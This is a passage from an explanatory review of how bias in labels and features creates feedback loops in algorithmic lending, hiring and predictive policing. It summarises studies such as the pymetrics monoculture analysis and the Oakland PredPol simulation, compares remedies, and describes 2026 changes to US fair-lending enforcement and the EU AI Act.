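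Blattner and Nelson suggest that the disparity could sustain itself, because people who can't borrow don't build up the records that would make their scores more precise. They call this "credit score hysteresis" but didn't observe it. They measured the association between thin files and inaccurate scores, and estimated how inaccurate scores lower approvals. They didn't measure how much thinner a file becomes after a rejection, which is needed to calculate the loop gain.

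### One hiring tool, many employers

Employers often buy their screening tools, so one company's models can affect an applicant's chances at many firms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens people by how they play online games. They cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each employer's role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a recruiter was unlikely to look at them further.

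Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant, so the tool seems to pass.

But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary, explains how an average can hide this with the example of a tool that may look balanced overall because it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

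These figures measure disparities in selection. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't calculate FNRs or tell whether label bias, proxy measurement bias or a real difference between groups caused the disparities. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

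The study also followed people who applied more than once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down by all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got no recommendation.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the shared vendor. For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections by different companies were roughly independent. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so accurate employers would tend to reject the same weak applicants even if they shared no software.

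They also calculated the results that 939 of the applicants would have got from 495 of the models. Even the least successful applicant would have received 52 recommendations. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the simulation restricted applicants to positions that had applicants in common with the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

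*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a reason to expect less exclusion than this when firms rank everyone identically but each hires the best person still available. If five such firms hire one person each, the fifth-ranked applicant loses out at four firms and gets the job at the last. The argument is sound for a ranking, but pymetrics used a pass mark, so someone below the mark stays below it even after stronger applicants have found work.

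### What repeated rejection does to later records

Pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. If the games understated someone's ability, perhaps because the person was ill that day, the same error could count against them at every employer they applied to through the tool during that period. Unlike the errors in the lending examples, this one can spread to other employers without retraining.

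The effects could also outlast the 330 days. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that a long period of unemployment reduces a person's chance of getting interviews. If one vendor's models wrongly reject someone everywhere they apply, that person may end up with a gap in their employment history, and another employer's model may then score them lower because of it. An error in the features would then have become a real difference between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues didn't follow people's careers, so this part of the loop is an inference.

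Employment gaps are also at issue in Mobley v. Workday, a proposed class action filed in 2023. Job seekers allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age, gender and disability, partly by treating such gaps as signs of disability. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that a federal judge let the main claims proceed in June 2026 but dismissed one concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing.

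The way pymetrics trained its models could create another loop. Applicants the tool rejects rarely become employees, so they rarely become positive examples for the next model. But they could be among the random profiles used as negative examples, if the database includes past applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not study retraining, so they don't show whether this happened.

### Replaying a firm's interviews

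Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied retraining in *Hiring as Exploration*, but only in a simulation on past applications. Their data come from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for professional jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

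Li and colleagues trained two models on the people whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, using whether each person was hired as the label. One model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, which raised the scores of unusual applicants about whom there was little data. Li and colleagues then ran both models on the applications from 2018 onwards in rounds of 100, and retrained them after each round. The models selected as many people as the recruiters had.

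| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The model without exploration more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, and the model with exploration more than doubled it. Both models seem to have selected applicants more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose.

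The last column relies on estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people whom the models selected. Li and colleagues estimated those outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews, which works only if recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data. They could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The people whom strict recruiters picked were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient ones picked, which suggests that recruiters knew little of importance beyond what was in the data.

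The bias in this study comes mainly from selective labels, since the models learned only from people who had been interviewed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may also be label bias, because the hiring decisions may themselves be biased, and exploration can't correct that.

The study is weaker evidence about how a gap changes over time than one would expect from its roughly 400 rounds. A model could add an applicant's outcome to its data only if the company had actually interviewed that person, and the company interviewed 2,275 of the 39,947 applicants in this period. If a model had chosen independently of the recruiters, they would have agreed on only about 130 people, compared with the 2,617 interviews in the original training data. The real overlap may have been larger, but Li and colleagues report no sign that either model learned during these 16 months. The difference between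 4.2% and 24.3% therefore probably reflects how the two models ranked people from the start, rather than a gap that widened over the rounds.

The share of Black and Hispanic applicants whom the exploring model chose showed no clear decline either. A model that was learning would have chosen fewer of them if they had done badly after interview, but with so few new outcomes, the lack of a clear decline is only weak evidence that they did not. Li and colleagues also tested artificial changes in applicants' quality, and the exploring model learned about these changes more effectively.

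### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. Using the city's police records on drug crime, they ran an algorithm that the makers of PredPol had published, and compared the results with estimates of drug use from public health data. Some areas, including West Oakland, had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as others, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

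Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that police who followed the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same across racial groups. This is label bias, as in the urn model of policing. The comparison depends on the health estimates of drug use, which could also contain errors.

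That result covers one round. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac assumed that police record more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm then kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use. The experiment supports the urn model's runaway behaviour, but the extra crime was an assumption, since no real officers were sent to these places to record what they found.

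Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports PredPol's objection that it avoids predicting drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Critics also pointed out that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The first objection is harder to answer because victims usually report stolen cars themselves, so a loop based on car theft should be weaker than one based on drug offences.

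### Evidence from successive rounds

The five studies provide much better evidence that errors affect decisions than that those decisions affect later data.

| Study | Bias | Effect on decisions | Effect of decisions on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Label bias | Measured | Not studied |
| Blattner and Nelson | Proxy measurement bias (extra noise) | Estimated with a model | Suggested |
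| Bommasani and colleagues | Unknown | Disparity measured, cause unknown | Not studied |
| Li and colleagues | Selective labels, perhaps label bias | Simulated on real applications | Simulated, with few new outcomes |
| Lum and Isaac | Label bias | Simulated on real police records | Assumed |

One reason for the imbalance is that outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, a problem that Obermeyer et al. and Bommasani et al. both describe. A study of retraining would need the company's old models and training data as well as its current ones.

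Some real systems may also update too rarely for a fast loop to develop. Li and colleagues note that firms commonly train a hiring model once and keep using it. Such a model can repeat the same error for years, but its decisions can't affect its training until someone retrains it. Li and colleagues also describe another common practice that would make the loop worse once the model is retrained. Some developers record everyone who wasn't interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired, just as the hypothetical lender records rejected applicants as defaulters.

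The closest thing to an observed feedback loop comes from employers hiring without algorithms. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action policies can produce lasting gains in minority representation, and a 1990 study by Whatley, which found something similar for firms that hired across racial lines after the First World War. The gains could have lasted because employers had undervalued these workers and learned otherwise by hiring them, or for other reasons, such as new employees recommending people they knew.

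## Which remedies work against which bias?

An institution can interrupt the feedback loop when it records outcomes, describes applicants, or turns predictions into decisions. A remedy applied at the wrong point usually leaves the original error in place and can add a new one.

### Correcting the labels

The most direct remedy for label bias is to use a better measure of the outcome. A lender could derive "repaid" from payment dates instead of a clerk's judgement. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm similarly reduced its bias by predicting health as well as cost. But a better measure affects only new loans. Once old errors have led the three-band lender to reject group B's middle band, it makes no new loans in that band, so the better measure has no effect there.

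Checking the old records avoids this problem. They list 472 of B's 1,000 past borrowers as defaulters, but 132 of those actually repaid. Suppose an auditor checks the payment dates of 100 of the 472, picked at random, and finds that 28 repaid. The lender can infer that about 132 of the 472 repaid. Adding them to the 528 borrowers recorded as repaying gives about 660 repayers, of whom the clerks recorded 80% correctly. Dividing the middle band's recorded repayment rate of 56% by 0.8 gives 70%, so the band gets loans again without any exploration. Sampling error puts the estimate between about 66% and 74%, which is still above the 60% cut-off.

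This calculation assumes that the clerks made errors at the same rate in every band. If that is doubtful, for example because they may have been stricter about late payment in some bands, the auditor should sample each band separately. When no document shows the true outcome, as with performance reviews, a second person has to judge the work again and may share the first reviewer's prejudice.

Reweighting needs no new labels, because the lender only changes how heavily each record counts when it trains its model. A simple version assumes that both groups have the same true repayment rate. B's records show 528 repayers instead of 660, so each counts as 1.25 people, and each of the 472 recorded defaulters counts as 0.72. B's estimated repayment rates become 82%, 69% and 35%, compared with true rates of 90%, 70% and 30%. The estimates are slightly off because the repayers wrongly recorded as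 defaulters are concentrated in the high band, but they lead to the right decisions.

If the records were correct and B's applicants did repay a fifth less often, the same weights would still raise the middle band's estimated repayment rate from 56% to 69%. The lender would make 300 loans in that band and 132 borrowers would default, leaving a net loss equal to the earnings from 30 repaid loans. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) object more generally in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that such corrections rely on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels.

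### Limiting what the features reveal

Isley and colleagues change the applicant's description rather than the biased labels. As the pooled lender showed, label bias leads a model to treat a group differently only if the model can identify that group. To measure how much bias reaches the model's predictions, they write two versions of each application, one as a man's and one as a woman's, changing names, pronouns and similar signals. The audit bias is the average difference between the model's predictions for the two versions.

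Suppose each label is the applicant's true score plus an error that depends only on gender, and averages eₘ for men and e_f for women. Let π(x) be the probability that someone with features x is a man. A model that fits these labels perfectly, but doesn't receive gender directly, predicts

ν(x) = μ(x) + e_f + (eₘ − e_f) π(x)

where μ(x) is the prediction it would make if the labels were accurate. Comparing the two versions of each application then gives

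audit bias = audit bias with accurate labels + (eₘ − e_f) × average change in π

The last product is the inherited bias. It is zero if rewriting an application doesn't change π, however wrong the labels are.

Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, mostly between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as true, then added an average of b points to men's scores and subtracted the same amount from women's, so eₘ − e_f is 2b. They turned the application documents into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a regression to predict the biased scores from them.

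Rewriting an application changed π by 0.91 on average. With accurate labels, the audit bias was −0.64 points, a small, rather uncertain advantage for women. The formula therefore gives men an advantage of 1.18 points at b = 1 and 3.91 points at b = 2.5. In a simulation that admitted the top 20% by predicted score, women's share of the admitted class fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the class had lower true scores. A different embedding revealed gender less clearly (π changed by 0.67), and the model inherited correspondingly less bias.

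Removing gender from the embeddings worked poorly. After the researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral ones, a model could still predict gender with a score of 0.81, down from 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. Adjusting the embeddings to remove their correlation with gender pushed admissions towards demographic parity, which penalises a group that is really stronger.

A third method averaged the predictions for the male and female versions. This guarantees zero audit bias, but it admitted fewer women than the rubric method described below. The small advantage for women in the original model probably came from missing information. For example, if women do more public service and the embedding captures public service badly, gender becomes a partial proxy for it. Averaging removed the information gender provided along with the bias.

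Rubric embeddings include only the information that experts consider relevant. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to define 396 measures, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of a recommendation, and used language models to score every application on them. The score for predicting gender from these embeddings fell to 0.62. The audit bias stayed close to zero at every value of b. Of all the methods, this one produced admitted classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

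As label bias grew, the ordinary embedding predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but the rubric predicted the original scores better. A university that compared the two models on its own biased records would therefore wrongly pick the embedding. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* similarly finds that extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse when labels are biased.

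The experiment favours the rubric because the rubric's measures came from the officers' scoring guide, and the officers' scores also served as the truth. In another test, with first-year grades as the true outcome, the rubric still selected students with higher grades. But only enrolled students had grades, so those labels were selective.

A rubric can't correct bias tied to a relevant feature. When Isley and colleagues gave a bonus to economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the audit bias stayed near zero. But the model learned to overvalue those majors, and the classes it selected eventually had lower true scores than those chosen with the ordinary embedding.

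A rubric also doesn't correct predictions that false labels have made too low. This matters little to a university that admits a fixed share of applicants, because lowering every prediction equally leaves the ranking unchanged. But a lender with a fixed break-even rate could still reject too many people from both groups, as the pooled lender does when clerks record 30% of B's repayers as defaulters.

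Isley and colleagues tested only one round, but the change in π would also affect the loop gain. If officers saw the model's predictions and repeated half of its bias in their next scores, the gain would be about 0.46 (half of 0.91) with the ordinary embedding and close to zero with the rubric.

### Correcting the features

When a feature understates one group's true values, hiding group membership makes the problem worse, as it did in Baumann and colleagues' simulation. The best remedy is to measure the feature properly. In the job-stability example, the lender could count parental leave as employment if the person returns to the same employer. This corrects the figures for both men and women who took leave, without changing those of women who took none. A lower cut-off for all women would not help the men who took leave, and it would favour women who took none.

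Group-specific cut-offs work against a known constant shift. In a hypothetical example, a group has 1,000 applicants whose true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The institution wants to accept the 159 whose quality is above 60.

| Error in the group's scores | Cut-off | Qualified people accepted, of 159 | Unqualified people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score 10 points too low | 60 | 23 | 0 |
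| Every score 10 points too low | 50 | 159 | 0 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 10 | 70 | 52 | 27 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 10 | 60 | 108 | 132 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 10 | 50 | 146 | 354 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5 | 60 | 124 | 61 |

If a bias lowers every applicant's score by ten points, the applicants stay in the right order, so lowering the cut-off by ten points corrects every decision. Noise changes the order, so lowering the cut-off admits more qualified applicants but also more unqualified ones, and no cut-off separates the qualified from the unqualified.

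Only more information reduces noise. Averaging four scores halves the standard deviation from 10 to 5, as in the last row, but only if their errors are independent. Blattner and Nelson found that better models of existing credit reports barely narrowed the gap in accuracy, so lenders probably need information from outside those reports.

In repeated selection, a group-specific cut-off can also go out of date. Suppose a lender sets group B's cut-off 20 points lower because B's scores are 20 points too low, and repaid loans gradually reduce the error to 5 points. If the lender keeps the old cut-off, it will accept people up to 15 points below its real standard. It therefore has to re-estimate the error regularly, which requires accurate labels.

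### Fairness rules reimposed every round

Reimposing a fairness rule can help because the lender keeps making loans to people whom false labels would exclude. Suppose the clerks have stopped making errors, but the old records still put the repayment rate of B's middle band at 56%. Under demographic parity, the three-band lender accepts the middle band in both groups. Of the 300 new loans to B's middle band, 210 are repaid, which raises the band's estimated rate to 63%. After this one round, the lender would accept the band even without the rule. If the clerks keep making errors, the estimate stays at 56% and the lender has to reimpose the rule every round.

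The argument against the rule is that the same records could be correct. B's middle band would then repay at 56%, and the rule would still require the lender to accept it. With the score changes used earlier, 75 points up for a repayment and 150 down for a default, each loan would lower the borrower's score by 24 points on average. Reimposing the rule would repeat that damage. Under label bias, the band really repays at 70%, so each loan raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average, provided the credit bureau receives the correct outcome.

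How often the extra borrowers repay decides between the two. In this example, they benefit on average if at least 67% repay. The lender could apply the rule for one round and check the new outcomes against payment dates. It should find about 210 repayments if the old labels were wrong and about 168 if they were right. These counts have a standard deviation of only eight or nine, so one round would be enough. But if the lender relied on clerks who were still making errors, it would count about 168 repayments in both cases.

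Proxy measurement bias makes the choice of remedy harder, since noisy scores can force the lender to accept more defaulters to equalise false negative rates across groups. Equalising the rates again in each round doesn't make the scores more accurate unless the extra loans also produce better credit files.

### Legal limits on randomness and group membership

Several of these remedies may be illegal for some institutions. Randomised acceptance can treat two similar applicants differently, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could violate European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. They consider the risk greatest when decisions have serious consequences, when treating individuals consistently is crucial, and when there are too few rounds for the institution to benefit from what it learns. Customers may also object, and people's views of a random procedure depend partly on how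 familiar it is.

US credit law is fairly strict about the use of group membership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau revised its anti-discrimination rules for lending in April 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a credit scoring system to use age, within limits, but no other protected characteristic. A lender therefore can't lower its cut-off for women to correct a shift in their scores. The three-band lender's separate estimates would also be unlawful if its groups were men and women, or racial groups.

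A model can still reproduce label bias through features that reveal group membership. The revised rules prohibit such features only if someone designs or applies them to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. The rules therefore prohibit a useful correction for proxy measurement bias but allow unintended label bias. The periodic checks in the CFPB commentary, such as comparing delinquency rates across score ranges, wouldn't reveal label bias because they use the lender's own loans and labels.

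The rules also limit exploration aimed at one group. For-profit lenders can run special programmes for people who wouldn't otherwise get credit, but can no longer select participants by race, colour, national origin or sex. The commentary's suggestions still include products for people who have little credit history or whose lenders don't report to credit bureaus, so a lender could probably explore among applicants with little credit history, whatever their group.

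### Enforcement in the United States

The revision also removed disparate-impact liability from the federal credit rules. Under that doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without a legitimate justification, even if the harm is unintended. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. In August, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended such enforcement.

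Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) therefore predicts that the rule will have its largest effects in areas such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans. State laws also remain in force, though the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

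The federal change also faces a lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed against the CFPB on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the plaintiffs' lawyers.

In hiring, the law still allows disparate-impact claims, but federal enforcement has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to close all charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, leaving workers to sue privately, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025). The agency also plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the 0.8 ratio that Bommasani and colleagues applied to pymetrics. In its agenda, it projected final action in November 2026 and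 an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### The European duty to address feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loop with suitable measures. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

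The duty clearly covers a model that updates itself after each new outcome. It is less clear whether it covers a lender that retrains its model separately each quarter and then releases a new version. It does not cover a hiring model that nobody updates. The Act also requires developers to examine their data for bias, but Ceccon and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to do this in practice.

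These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers lending and hiring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Remedies, requirements and failures

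| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording a better outcome | Label bias | An independent record, such as payment dates | Rejected applicants still produce no outcomes |
| Re-rating a sample of old records | Label bias | Verified outcomes from every score band | The second rater shares the first one's bias |
| Reweighting | Label bias | The error rates, or the true difference between groups | It treats a real difference as an error |
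| Rubric embeddings | Label bias that enters through features revealing the group | Expert criteria and applications scored on them | Bias attached to a relevant feature remains |
| Measuring features better | Proxy measurement bias | A more accurate source for the same quality | The new source has the same gaps |
| More data for thin records | Proxy measurement bias (extra noise) | Several measurements with independent errors | Shared errors don't average out |
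| Group-specific cut-offs | Proxy measurement bias (constant shift) | Group membership and accurate labels | They can't correct noise, go out of date and may be illegal |
| Demographic parity in every round | Label bias, if the groups are really equal | Group membership and verified outcomes for the extra people accepted | It harms borrowers who can't repay if the difference is real |
| Exploration | Selective labels | Accurate outcomes for people the rule would reject | False labels make the lender more confident in a wrong estimate |
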